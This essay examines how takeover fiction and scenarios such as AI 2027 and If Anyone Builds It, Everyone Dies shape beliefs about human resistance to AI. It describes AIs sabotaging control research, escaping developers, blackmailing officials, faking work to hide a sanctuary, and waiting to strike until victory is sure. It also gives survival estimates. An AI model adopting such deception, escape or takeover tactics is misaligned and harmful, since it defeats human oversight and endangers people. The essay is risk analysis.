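In Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), America, Russia and China each build a giant computer to run a world war that has become too complicated for people. One of them becomes self-aware, links itself with the others and kills everyone except four men and one woman. The combined machine, AM, hates humanity for creating it with a mind but no freedom to use it. It has kept the five alive underground for 109 years to torture them.

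The captives live inside the machine, so they can't hide, and AM won't let them starve. During a brief lapse in its attention, two of them kill the other three, and the narrator, Ted, then kills his accomplice so that AM can no longer hurt her. AM changes Ted's body into something that can't harm itself. The killings are arguably successful sabotage, because they deprive AM of something it wanted, but they reduce the human population from five to one.

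### Scenarios in which the war never starts

The remaining three works are meant to describe something that could actually happen. The most detailed is *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues, which tells the story of the next few years almost month by month. People keep control of AI in one ending, "slowdown", and lose it in the other, "race".

In both endings, a fictional American company called OpenBrain finds signs that its best AI, Agent-4, is sabotaging research meant to keep it under control. The race ending begins when a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, with a Chinese competitor only two months behind. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, whose real purpose is to make the world safe for Agent-4.

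By December 2027 Agent-5 could try to seize power openly, but people could probably still shut it down, so it seeks political influence instead. It gives officials excellent advice, trades small favors and occasionally blackmails someone when it is sure that nobody will find out. Most people are enjoying a very good Christmas during what the scenario calls "probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of controlling their future.

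The killing starts two and a half years later. Until then, AI cures most diseases, ends poverty and gives people a luxurious income without work. Everyone knows that the machines could overpower them, but each week without an attack makes one seem less likely. In mid-2030, people are getting in the way of the AI's factories and solar panels, so it uses biological weapons that kill most of humanity within hours. Drones hunt down the few survivors in bunkers and submarines. The machines keep brain scans of the dead for possible study or revival. They also keep some bioengineered creatures, distantly based on humans, that sit in offices and approve of everything.

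In *AI 2027*, people lose control over a few months of 2027 without any fighting, and the population dies in a day or so in 2030. A resistance would have had to start during the prosperous years between, when its recruiters would have had to ask people to give up the best living standards in history on circumstantial evidence.

*How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025), a story by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer, has a shorter timeline. An AI called U3 escapes its developers' control, helps bring about a war between the United States and China, and releases engineered diseases. Most people die, but U3 keeps a small number alive in closed habitats, where they are safe in roughly the way animals in a good zoo are.

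The middle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a story in which no humans survive. In SuperSummary's account of the opening, a company named Galvanic has just finished training an advanced reasoning model called Sable. Sable escapes, hides its activities and wipes out humanity with an engineered disease. Its first targets are AI researchers, according to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*.

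The book's pandemic comes in several waves, which the group AI in Context simplified in its 40-minute video of the story, according to its notes, *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies and the video*. Spreading out the deaths matters to the plot because Sable still needs people to keep its power and computers running. The pandemic makes the survivors depend more on AI and robots, and they help to build their own replacements.

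In *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares call their scenario one of many ways things could go and warn readers not to fixate on one narrative. *AI 2027* states predictive accuracy as its goal, but it also compares guessing a superhuman AI's strategy to guessing the moves of a much better chess player. The three scenarios are therefore weak evidence for any particular method of attack. They do show that people who take the danger seriously can write a detailed account of human defeat that includes no resistance leader like John Connor.

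### What the film counts measure

*What 100 Years of Movies Say About the Probability of AI Doom*, by the science fiction author Jason Boyd, sorts a larger sample of 157 films by outcome. People stop the threat in 81, there is no AI catastrophe in 56, and the machines win in 20, or about 13 percent. Without the 56 films that have no catastrophe, the machines win in about one in five. These figures are rough. The article elsewhere mentions a dataset of 61 films and puts machine victories at one in nine, perhaps because parts of it describe an earlier version.

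A bigger difficulty with using the count here is that Boyd has no category for losing first and winning later. Boyd classes *The Terminator* as a threat averted ("Sort of," Boyd adds), although Skynet's war still lies ahead when the film ends, and *The Matrix* as a machine victory, although its sequels end in a truce. A film in which people lose the world, fight for thirty years and win it back could reasonably be classed either way. Going by the count, film audiences mostly see people beat AI, but it doesn't show how often they see a defeated humanity recover.

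Two other surveys cover the role of AI in films, but not what happens to the people. *The Fictional Archetypes of AI* (Peiro, Loup and Aroles, 2025) used text-analysis software on 565 pages of synopses for 113 films from the Internet Movie Database. The analysis produced six groups: support, antagonist, relationship, production, rule and institution. These describe the part AI plays in a film, and an antagonist can win or lose. The newsletter Stat Significant also worked from plot summaries and found that AI is a villain about half the time, a share that has stayed steady for seventy years.

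### What a long resistance depends on

In stories where people fight on for years, one or more of three conditions often holds: the machines are divided, they need or want people, or they have a single weak point. If the machines need or want people, that helps explain why anyone survives. Divisions among the machines give survivors room to fight, and a weak point gives them a way to win. Whether real AI would meet any of these conditions is a separate question.

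Being needed or wanted by the machines helps a resistance least. It keeps people alive in the Matrix's pods, Archos's camps and several of Pulver's zones, but also in "With Folded Hands" and AM's caverns, where they can do almost nothing. A great deal depends on how closely the machines watch people. Skynet's prisoners could storm the camp wire together, but Williamson's humanoids don't let anyone use even a screwdriver unsupervised.

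An AI can also stop needing people. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, Agent-5 still relies on human workers in 2028, directing them through phones and augmented-reality glasses as they build its factories. A general strike then would presumably have hurt it badly, but at this stage it pays extremely well and nearly everyone likes it. By the end of that year, the American and Chinese factories are making a million robots a month, and the workers are losing their bargaining power.

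Divided machines are more useful to rebels, who can get help from something as strong as the enemy. Such help lets people win in *Robopocalypse* and saves Zion from destruction in *The Matrix Revolutions*. But the machines may settle their differences. Ellison's three computers become one before they turn on humanity. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AIs have different goals but would rather not fight, so they design a joint successor to carry out a compromise. Each side replaces its old AI with the new one in stages, while the other side checks. If one side cheats partway through, it has to fight the portion of its own hardware that has already switched over. People welcome the agreement as a peace treaty, but it leaves them no rival AI to ally with.

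Pulver's AIs also have a treaty, but a much worse one. It sets borders and trade rules but leaves 18 rulers who distrust one another, and the human resistance depends on that distrust to survive.

A single weak point matters most at the end of a war, as with Skynet's defense grid and Archos's hole in Alaska. Boyd observes that film characters can usually deal with an AI that has one body, but struggle when it is part of the infrastructure, with no one server to blow up. Many films get around this by assuming that "the system can still be located." But locating it isn't always enough. Sledge knows exactly where the humanoids' center is because he built it, and he still can't touch it.

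In *Reign of Steel*, the AI that rules Africa south of the Sahara destroyed its backup because it feared the copy had become corrupted. It now has only one computer, whose location is its most important secret. Rebels who found that computer could free most of a continent, but they would still face 17 other AIs.

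## Why the defeat stays offstage, and what that does to the story as evidence

In most of these stories the machines win offstage, and a character reports their victory or the story skips it. Cameron kept it offstage in *The Terminator* because he had about $6 million to make the film and knew it would compete with the big effects films. In *How to direct a 'Terminator'*, a Starlog interview, he told Cleaver (1984) that a film that spends too little on its effects ends up "showing people things they don't want to see." He therefore set the story in 1984 Los Angeles, made the main character the girl next door, and showed the future only briefly.

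Cameron also advised other writers that one painted shot of a castle, followed by a scene on two indoor sets, is affordable. If the characters go out onto the parapets, back through 14 rooms and up to the roof, the same scene costs four times as much and is probably no more dramatic. Filming a thirty-year war against a mechanized army would have cost far more than the longer castle scene.

The idea for the film also began with a dream rather than with the war. In the BFI's *The Terminator came to me in a dream*, Cameron recalls being ill in a cheap hotel in Rome in 1981 and dreaming of a chrome skeleton coming out of a fire. He sketched it on the hotel stationery, in one drawing showing it threatening a woman as she crawled away, and the sketches became the end of the film almost exactly. The future war explains who built the skeleton and why it is chasing her. Cameron thought a nuclear war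 was "very possible, even likely, given enough time," but he doesn't estimate in either interview how the survivors would do against the machines.

Guerrilla Games had the setting of *Horizon Zero Dawn* before it had a catastrophe to explain it. The game began from three pillars: lush nature, robotic dinosaurs and a red-headed lead. In an interview with PlayStation, John Gonzalez, who joined later as narrative director, gives the third pillar as people living in tribes. Both versions fit the early concept picture he describes in Vice's *Assembling Aloy*, which shows a red-haired tribal hunter. When he arrived, nobody had really worked out how these things came to exist in the same world.

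The premises of *Horizon Zero Dawn* were hard to reconcile. In Kotaku's *Horizon Zero Dawn's Narrative Director Says They Spent 'Hundreds' Of Hours*, Gonzalez asks why people would forget technology "if technology was all around them". His earlier game, *Fallout: New Vegas*, needed only a sentence of history, because the bomb had dropped and the game showed what was left. *Horizon* took hundreds of hours of planning before anyone wrote a line of dialogue. In Digital Trends' *Don't let the robot dinos fool you*, he describes imagining how today's world would reach some tremendous cataclysm and what would come after it, checking throughout that the story made sense.

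This method is careful, but it starts from the setting it has to explain. Gonzalez needed a disaster that would leave tribes living among robots with no memory of the old world. If survivors had fought on for a few generations, they would have told their children what the machines were, and the setting would no longer have made sense. Killing everyone and erasing the archive solves this problem, which may be why the defeat in *Horizon* is so much more complete than those in *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*. Finding the past that best explains a world of tribes and robot dinosaurs is different from predicting what a runaway swarm would probably do, because most of the possible outcomes would not produce a world that Guerrilla could use.

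The Wachowskis worked out the history of their war, so a lack of ideas can't be why the first *Matrix* film leaves it out. They told fans in a 1999 online chat, excerpted in *Q&A Reloaded* (2003), that they had written the history behind Morpheus's speech in a fair amount of detail and hoped to tell it as an anime series. Aleksandar Hemon, who co-wrote *The Matrix Resurrections*, remembers Lana Wachowski talking about the backstory for hours, and told Gizmodo that the sisters had "imagined more than was necessary for the story itself."

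The history did become an anime, *The Second Renaissance*. The producer Michael Arias told Peszko in *Deeper into the Animatrix* that the Wachowskis wrote the treatments for it. Its director, Mahiro Maeda, had trouble turning the history into a story. In Matrix Fans' 2002 *Interview with Mahiro Maeda*, he compares it to a lecture given by an artificial intelligence and says his first and most difficult problem was keeping it from feeling stiff. He considered adding a character through whose eyes the audience would watch events, but decided to present them through the machines' own archive. The finished shorts cover the whole fall of humanity in 18 minutes.

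### Two minutes for two centuries

The French literary theorist Gérard Genette developed terms for this kind of compression. In *Narrative Discourse* (1980, first published in French in 1972), he separates the time a story covers from the space its telling takes up, which is pages in a book and, by extension, minutes in a film. Comparing the two gives a story's pace, which a blog summary, *"Order, Duration and Frequency" by Gerard Genette* (2012), measures in pages per minute of events.

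In a scene, the telling takes about as long as the events, as when two characters talk and the audience hears every line. A summary covers events in much less time than they took. In an ellipsis, time passes in the story but the telling skips it. In a pause, the telling continues while nothing happens, as in a long description of a room.

The Matrix scene in which Morpheus tells Neo about the past uses three of these at once. His account of the war and its result lasts about two minutes and, by his own dating, covers about two centuries. The conversation is a scene, because the audience hears him at the speed he talks, but the history he tells is a summary that moves at roughly a century a minute, some 50 million times as fast as the conversation. The ellipsis comes in the middle, when Morpheus goes from the scorched sky straight to the fields of pods without saying how people lost. Bill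 Pope, the film's cinematographer, explains the defeat in American Cinematographer's *Flashback The Matrix* by saying that the machines "outsmarted us", and the film itself offers little more.

Later in the same film, Neo dodges an agent's bullets on a rooftop, and a second or two of action is stretched to several times that length. This works because the audience wants to know whether Neo will be hit, but they have never met any of the people who lost the war.

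### Where the choices are

A plot usually follows someone who wants something and whose decisions affect whether they get it. A fast machine victory leaves very few people like that. Beforehand, most of the victims don't know there is anything to decide. During a day of missiles, their decisions hardly matter, and afterward they may be dead. A writer who wants the machines to win quickly is therefore better off setting the plot before the defeat, when someone might prevent it, or long after, when someone might undo it. Cameron used both periods by sending characters from the later one back to the earlier one.

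The enemy also has to be beatable. This is especially clear in games like *Horizon*, where the player has to win many fights with a bow and a spear. Guerrilla gave its robots soft spots for arrows to hit, and programmed them so that while one attacks, the others circle and wait their turn. Real combat robots would have no reason to take turns, but few players would get far if the whole group attacked at once.

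Gonzalez also wanted Aloy to have a personal reason to explore. She doesn't know who her parents were, and looking for them leads her into the ruins, where she learns what happened to the old world. He had to pace the answers so that each one would make players want the next. This kind of mystery needs the defeat to be in the past, because an opening chapter that showed the swarm eating the planet would have given away most of what the player spends the game finding out.

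Another filter is that somebody has to survive to tell the story. Bostrom (2002) makes a similar point about real history in *Existential Risks*. The survival of life on Earth so far is weak evidence that life is hardy, because nobody is left to notice on planets where it died out. Reese can tell Sarah about the war because he lived through it, whereas a future in which everyone died would have had nobody to send back.

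### Good-story bias and fictional evidence

In the same paper, Bostrom describes a good-story bias. If people's sense of which futures are realistic comes partly from films, television and novels, they will tend to overestimate the probability of futures that make good stories, because those feel familiar. Bostrom asks when the reader last saw a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct, with no warning and no other civilization taking over. This may be much more probable than a future in which heroes fight off an invasion of robot warriors, but it "wouldn't be much fun to watch." Bostrom recommends giving boring futures more credence and dramatic ones less, which might also raise the estimated probability of existential disasters as a group.

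Bostrom is careful to begin the argument with "suppose". The paper describes the research on how people misjudge risks as ambiguous, and warns against applying even firm findings about personal risks directly to the end of the world. The remedy gives the direction in which to adjust our estimates, but not the amount. Many futures are boring, and the dullest is probably one in which AI never tries to take over. If we judge John Connor's war less likely, we have as much reason to raise the probability of that future as that of sudden extinction.

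The Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, defines the bias slightly differently, as optimizing predictions to sound good as stories. By this definition, someone who had never seen *The Terminator* could still make the mistake by preferring the forecast with the better ending.

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that correcting for such biases isn't enough. LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence* traces the phrase in its title to a talk he gave in 2003, and he made the full argument in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (Yudkowsky, 2007). A forecaster can assign probabilities to several outcomes, but a novelist has to choose one. The essay parodies a story written like a forecast, in which the hero creeps into an alien spaceship armed with a titanium sword (30 percent probability), a crowbar (20 percent) or a shimmering black discus (45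 percent). Novelists instead add one specific detail after another, and each detail makes the whole story less probable. A short name such as "The Matrix" then makes the story feel like a single idea.

Yudkowsky measures this problem in bits, where one bit is enough evidence to halve the number of possibilities. Singling out the future of *The Matrix* from all possible futures might take 100 bits. Anyone who begins by asking whether AI will put people in pods skips nearly all the work of narrowing the possibilities, as if they already had 98 of those bits and only about four candidates remained.

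Anyone who asks whether Connor's army could win assumes that there are survivors, that they can find one another, that the machines fight with guns, and that there is a defense grid to smash. A pessimist who argues that Connor would lose still assumes there would be a war. Yudkowsky complains that *The Matrix* makes people think of robot armies beating humans after a long struggle, rather than a superintelligence that wins almost at once, and that it directs attention to who would win.

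Yudkowsky admits he has committed the fallacy too. During a discussion of whether connecting brains to computers would make people much smarter, someone brought up Tunç Blumenthal, a character in Vernor Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* who has the most advanced technology of any of the book's time travelers but doesn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky indignantly replied that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then realized that Tunç didn't exist. Vinge had simply chosen to write the character that way, perhaps because it matched his best forecast and perhaps for other reasons. Yudkowsky says such a choice still deserves "an appropriate weight of evidence."

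### How far a story should move a probability

The appropriate weight depends on how often writers would tell the same story if the world were different. Suppose someone gives a 20 percent probability to the claim that a long human resistance after an AI takeover is realistic, and then sees a film that shows one. Suppose also that writers of such films show a resistance 90 percent of the time if it is realistic, and 90 percent of the time if it isn't, because the plot needs one either way. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

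P(realistic, given the film) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.18 / 0.90 = 20 percent.

The film has made no difference. If writers care a little about realism, and show a resistance only 80 percent of the time when it isn't realistic, the sum becomes

P(realistic, given the film) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.82 ≈ 22 percent.

Only the ratio between the two rates matters. Here it is 90 to 80, so each film multiplies the odds by 1.125. Ten films would raise the probability from 20 percent to about 45 percent if their writers had all decided independently. Over years of watching films, these small updates could make a long war seem about as likely as not. But if the ten films are two originals and eight imitations, the probability should rise only to about 24 percent.

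At the same rates, a film with no resistance is stronger evidence than one with a resistance. Writers would make a film without one 10 percent of the time if resistance were realistic and 20 percent of the time if it weren't, so seeing such a film should cut the probability that resistance is realistic from 20 percent to about 11. This holds only if the writers chose the unusual ending at least partly for realism. *Horizon* has no resistance after its first war, but Gonzalez's interviews suggest that this was mostly because of the tribes and the robot dinosaurs.

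All these rates are invented, and it is hard to see how anyone would measure the real ones. They probably differ between parts of a story. Cameron thought a nuclear war was likely, so Skynet's missiles are at least weak evidence of what a worried and well-read person expected in the early 1980s. The time-travel plot needed a human victory whatever he thought of humanity's chances, so the ratio for that victory is very close to one.

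### What a story can show anyway

A story can be poor evidence and still teach something, as a thought experiment does. Galileo attacked the idea that heavier bodies fall faster by imagining a light stone tied to a heavy one. If the idea were right, the light stone should slow the heavy one, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair weighs more than the heavy stone, so it should also fall faster. These predictions conflict, which shows a problem with the idea without an experiment. It doesn't matter that Galileo made up the example or had a side in the argument, because anyone can check the reasoning.

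Parts of the machine-war stories raise useful questions about a real takeover. Like Zion's people, real rebels might be unable to tell why they were still alive. Gonzalez's question about forgotten technology is also useful, because people surrounded by working machines wouldn't easily lose all knowledge of them. Anyone who predicts that a takeover would return humanity to tribal life has to explain what would stop parents from teaching their children.

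A story's mistakes can be just as useful. Skynet's factories are unexplained, and a real AI that attacked people before it could do without their labor would have trouble running its own. By contrast, the defense grid is smashed in 2029 only because Cameron decided it would be. A rough test is whether the lesson would still hold if the author had chosen a different ending.

Some readers find another use for fiction. The post *Learning from counterfactuals* (2020) credits Wei Dai, a regular writer on LessWrong, with the idea of "fictional insight", where a story introduces a hypothesis that the reader had never considered and so had given no probability. The story can help even if it provides no evidence that the hypothesis is true.

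Yudkowsky argues in his essay that a story brings to mind one future out of an enormous number, and that people may then stop looking for others. He considers this the worst effect of borrowing other people's imaginations, because it stops people from using their own. Both points seem right, and they are a reason to read several stories that contradict one another. Someone who has Skynet's bombs, the Matrix's pods and Faro's swarm all in mind will find it harder to treat any one of them as the normal way for machines to win.

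### Stories written as warnings

People who write about AI risk usually want to prevent a disaster, and this also affects which stories they tell. It applies to the recent scenarios in which nearly everyone dies at once, such as the race ending of *AI 2027*, even though a sudden plague is close to the boring ending that Bostrom thinks filmmakers avoid. Bostrom's own paper calls for more public awareness of existential risks, so that people can have a constructive debate about what to do. A final defeat serves that purpose better than a long war, because a scenario with forty years of guerrilla fighting and a fair chance of victory would suggest to readers that they could deal with the problem later.

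A story meant as a warning can also have a plot without survivors. The choices that matter in *AI 2027* come before the defeat, above all the committee's 6–4 vote to keep using Agent-4. After that, only the reader's decisions still count, because the vote hasn't happened in the real world.

Yudkowsky's complaint about novelists also applies to these scenarios, including the one in his own book with Soares. That story has to pick one company for its AI, Sable, to escape from, one escape route, and one disease for it to release. Yudkowsky and Soares warn readers not to fixate on one narrative, which helps, as does the second ending of *AI 2027*, in which people keep control. But neither work shows a long resistance, and a reader could easily mistake its absence for a finding about what would happen.

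The scenarios could still be right. People generally warn about things they believe in, and anyone can judge these writers' arguments for a quick defeat without the story. Writers who want to warn people can also choose different endings. People win in *The Terminator*, which its makers also meant as a warning, and Clymer's scenario leaves some people alive. The ending a writer chooses is therefore probably some evidence of what the writer expects, though weaker evidence than a plain forecast from the same person.

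How much less depends, again, on the rates. Suppose that writers of warnings end with sudden death 95 percent of the time if a long resistance is unrealistic, and 85 percent of the time if it is realistic. Someone who gives a long resistance a 20 percent chance of being realistic and reads one warning that ends in sudden death should come down to about 18 percent. If they then watch *The Terminator*, the earlier rates of 90 and 80 percent bring the probability back to about 20 percent.

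## Arguments about whether survivors could fight

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence would strike only when it was sure to win, so no war would follow. An AI that can foresee how a fight would go has no reason to start one it might lose. It can behave well, prepare in secret, and wait. AI Impacts, a research group, quotes Yudkowsky's 2022 description of the result: "everybody on the face of the Earth suddenly falls over dead."

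In the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the chapter on fighting an AI is titled "We'd Lose". *Resources for Chapter 6*, on the book's website, discusses why people would struggle to contain such an AI or keep up with it. A review in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, lists whether a misaligned AI would succeed as one of three questions the book leaves open.

The argument requires an AI that is very capable and can also wait safely. Suppose an AI would win 70 percent of the time if it attacked today and 99 percent if it attacked in a year, but its developers have a 40 percent chance of catching or replacing it before then. Waiting gives it a 0.6 × 0.99, or about 59 percent, chance of winning, so it does better to attack now, even with a 30 percent chance of losing, and the result is a messy war. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably answer that a real superintelligence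 could hide for a year without much risk. That may be right, but then the prediction of no war depends on how well the AI can hide.

### Winning by numbers

Karnofsky's 2022 argument on Cold Takes depends on the number of AIs rather than on superintelligence. He describes several hundred million copies of a roughly human-level AI, which would outnumber the American armed forces, including reserves, by more than a hundred to one and equal 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and run more copies.

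Karnofsky accepts that people could make a takeover harder by switching off the servers, especially early on, when an army could attack the few places that hold most of them. The AIs would need what he calls an "AI headquarters", a site where they can run servers and factories without interference. They might pay or blackmail people to rent one for them, or fake their work so well that a company doesn't notice what its own servers are doing. From outside, the site might look like a rich and somewhat shady business. By the time its purpose was clear, the AIs might have enough weapons there to make governments hesitate to attack, as they do with many small countries today.

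In this account the AIs start out as the insurgents. They hide, recruit, find a sanctuary and avoid isolated attacks that would fail, and Karnofsky compares them to the rebels in a civil war. If the AIs won, people would have to try the same tactics with much worse prospects. A huge population of AIs could fit into a small underground site, while a human army in hiding needs food, water and shelter for its children. The AIs would also have human helpers, some of whom would sincerely support them, and the dogs that Reese's resistance uses to detect Terminators couldn't identify a human informer.

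War is more plausible in Karnofsky's scenario than in Yudkowsky and Soares's, because some of his AIs' plans would presumably fail in public. But much of his conclusion depends on his assumption, made for the sake of argument, that AIs around the world would coordinate against humanity. If most of the AIs kept doing their jobs, the others would commit crimes but probably wouldn't take over.

### How many people would be left

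Ryan Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research give unusually explicit estimates of how many people would survive. If misaligned AIs take over, Greenblatt expects about half of the people then alive to die and puts the chance of human extinction at around 25 percent. Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, but explains the reasoning behind the numbers.

The largest risk of extinction comes from industrial expansion, because an AI that didn't care about people at all would end up killing them as its industry took over the planet. Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps an 85 percent chance that the AI has at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and about a 20 percent chance that a slight motive isn't enough, because the AI is in a hurry, is racing other AIs, or never gets around to acting on something it cares so little about. That gives people a 68 percent chance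 (0.85 × 0.8) of being safe from the expansion. The odds are a little better than that because some AIs might care a good deal more, and others might not want to expand quickly.

| Cause of death | Chance that it kills everyone | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people die on average |
| AIs that actively want to kill people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if expansion hasn't killed everyone | About 25% of people on average, on the same condition |

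Greenblatt rounds the combined chance of extinction to 25 percent and expects about 35 percent of people to die in the other 75 percent of cases. The expected share of deaths is then 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about half. Greenblatt gives no probability that the survivors could fight, and many of them would be alive because the AI chose to spare them.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues in a reply to Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that sparing people would take almost none of an AI's resources. He guesses that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Most of that gain is time, since keeping the Earth livable might slow the AI down by about a month. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people would spend far more than that on protecting nature, or on respecting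 gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Even a very faint preference for or against people would therefore matter more to the AI than the gain. Christiano still thinks there is about a 50 percent chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths, mostly for reasons other than this gain.

John Clark Levin, writing in 2026, disagrees with Greenblatt and expects either few deaths or extinction, with little in between. Levin's estimates cover all futures, including those with no takeover:

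- a 29 percent chance of extinction, or of a tiny remnant living as if in a zoo
- an 8 percent chance that a superintelligence kills more than 1 percent but less than 99 percent of people
- a 63 percent chance that it kills less than 1 percent

Levin expects about 89 percent of people to die if a takeover happens. This figure results if takeovers make up the first two groups, which are 29 and 8 percent of futures, and if everyone dies in the first group and half of humanity dies on average in the second: (29 + 4) / 37 ≈ 89 percent.

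Levin mainly argues that people would resist desperately, which would push the AI to exterminate them. Levin also compares a takeover to an airliner crash. Most accidents kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill around half. The comparison is not very convincing, because passengers are all in one aircraft and people are scattered across a planet. Plagues, for instance, have often killed only a third of a population. Levin's better point is that a superintelligence might have the means to kill humanity many times over, so it would stop halfway only if it chose to.

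Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would weigh the tradeoffs as carefully as Christiano and Greenblatt suppose. When current AI defies people, it usually does so because it has lapsed into a confused or malicious persona. An AI like that might kill everyone even at great risk to itself, no matter how much effort it could save by sparing them.

If Levin is right, resistance is one reason extinction is likely. An AI that would spare peaceful survivors if doing so took a trillionth of its resources might not spare people who keep attacking its power plants. A resistance can last only if something stops the machines from destroying it. The five main possibilities are that the AI still needs human labor, that it ignores survivors, that it values them, that power is split among rival AIs, and that the AI is less capable than people feared.

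### If the machines still need people

An AI that killed everyone today would soon stop running, because people operate the power plants that supply it. AI Impacts therefore calls murdering all humans suicide for the AI. Humans would lose this protection if AI became self-sufficient. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, defines self-sufficient AI as a population of AIs, together with its chips, factories, power plants and robots, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. This definition covers the whole supply chain, so robots would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, put up buildings to hold them, and repair whatever broke, including one another.

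The economy is a long way from running without people. In another post for Planned Obsolescence, her newsletter, Cotra notes that removing all the people would cut output to zero in every major sector. A combine harvester makes a farmer far more productive, but it would sit idle if there were no farmers. She uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines can only just keep a sector going by themselves, and thinks AI research may reach it well before mining or chip production.

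Machines that need human labor have a reason to keep some people alive, and those people can resist by striking, working slowly or breaking things. But the machines may not need many people. In a debate with the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AIs. Fifty million would be about 0.6 percent of humanity. A machine ruler could keep the chip engineers, the miners and the farmers who feed them, and have no need for guerrillas.

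An AI would need fewer people as robots take over more jobs. Cotra argues that it matters a great deal whether an AI needs a million people or a thousand, because it could probably find a thousand who would cooperate willingly or under threat. She asks Lee to imagine workers who wear cameras on their heads and take instructions from an AI through earpieces. Lee thinks this would be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything, though it would require tens of millions of workers. Lee hopes people wouldn't put up with it, but the cameras would make it hard to plan a strike.

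Expert workers might have a lot of bargaining power even though there are few of them. Lee points out that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left their machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings keep a particular machine from failing, and much of this knowledge exists only in their heads. A few of them could do more damage by withholding this knowledge than an armed battalion could. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that later AIs may be good enough at experimenting to work it out.

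They disagree mainly about how long this protection will last. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. Lee's median estimate is 50 years. He gives it less than a 10 percent chance of happening within 20 years, and a 10 or 20 percent chance of never happening. They differ partly because Cotra thinks a superintelligence might bypass ordinary robots by designing tiny self-copying machines.

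An AI could also take over before becoming self-sufficient. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra says AIs could plausibly hold firm control of the world while still depending on people for important physical work. Workers who wanted to resist would then have to act before robots could replace them, and they would be building those robots themselves.

### What robots could do by late 2026

Robots have recently improved fast. On November 10, Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) introduced a new Google DeepMind model for controlling robots. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the model's trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot, Apollo 2, picked metal brackets from bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put them in the right containers. One AI model kept track of the job while another moved the arms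 and hands, and the robot succeeded 96 percent of the time. Google DeepMind did not say how many attempts the robot made, how long the job lasted or how fast the line was running.

General-purpose language models can control robots too, but how well they do so depends heavily on how they are connected to the robot. The Frontier Red Team at Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they control the joints directly, but can do real tasks when they supervise a controller that already handles movement. *Robot-Use Agents* adds that the models are slow to respond, which leaves long gaps between commands, though it expects this to improve.

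None of this amounts to an economy that could run without people. With a 96 percent success rate, Apollo 2 fails about once in 25 attempts, and somebody has to notice and fix the mistake. If a job took 50 steps, each with the same success rate, the robot would finish the job without an error only about 13 percent of the time. The Mercedes robot did one task in a factory where people did much of the rest, and other people supplied the power and parts. Lee thinks repairs are a large part of the problem, because a robot that has to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow can't replace a worker who can work for decades.

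Robots' hands have been another weakness, at least until recently. According to Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, Google DeepMind's previous model succeeded in 92 percent of attempts to unscrew a light bulb, but only 36 percent of attempts to screw one in and 44 percent of attempts to tie a trash bag. Lee suspects that robots need something like the human sense of touch. But in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of everyday tests says he "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras alone. He had expected them to need a sense of force to insert a key or spread peanut butter, but more video demonstrations were enough.

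The number of robots could also grow quickly. Cotra believes that companies make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids a year. If output started at 10,000 and doubled every year, companies would have made about 20 million after eleven years, close to her guess of how many people AI needs now. The comparison assumes each robot is as useful and durable as a person, which Lee doubts.

### If the machines don't bother with survivors

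An AI running the planet might tolerate a few million scattered humans, much as people tolerate rats in their cities without waging total war on them. The humans would survive and perhaps have some freedom to fight, as long as the fighting didn't matter to the AI. If their resistance began to succeed, the AI would have reason to respond.

Survivors might lose this protection without doing anything. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?* that material resources help with almost any goal. People didn't evolve to care about what lies a hundred meters underground, but they dig enormous pit mines because they want things made of metal. Soares applies the same reasoning to the Sun in *But why would the AI kill us?* An AI that surrounded the Sun with machines to collect its energy would freeze the Earth, even if it had no hostility toward the people living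 there.

Ordinary industry could do it sooner. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. An industry that used a thousand times as much power as people do now, from fusion or another source that adds heat, would warm the planet by something like 10°C even before feedbacks such as melting ice. Output that doubled every year would reach that level in ten years, and guerrillas who could hide from patrols would still be exposed to the heat.

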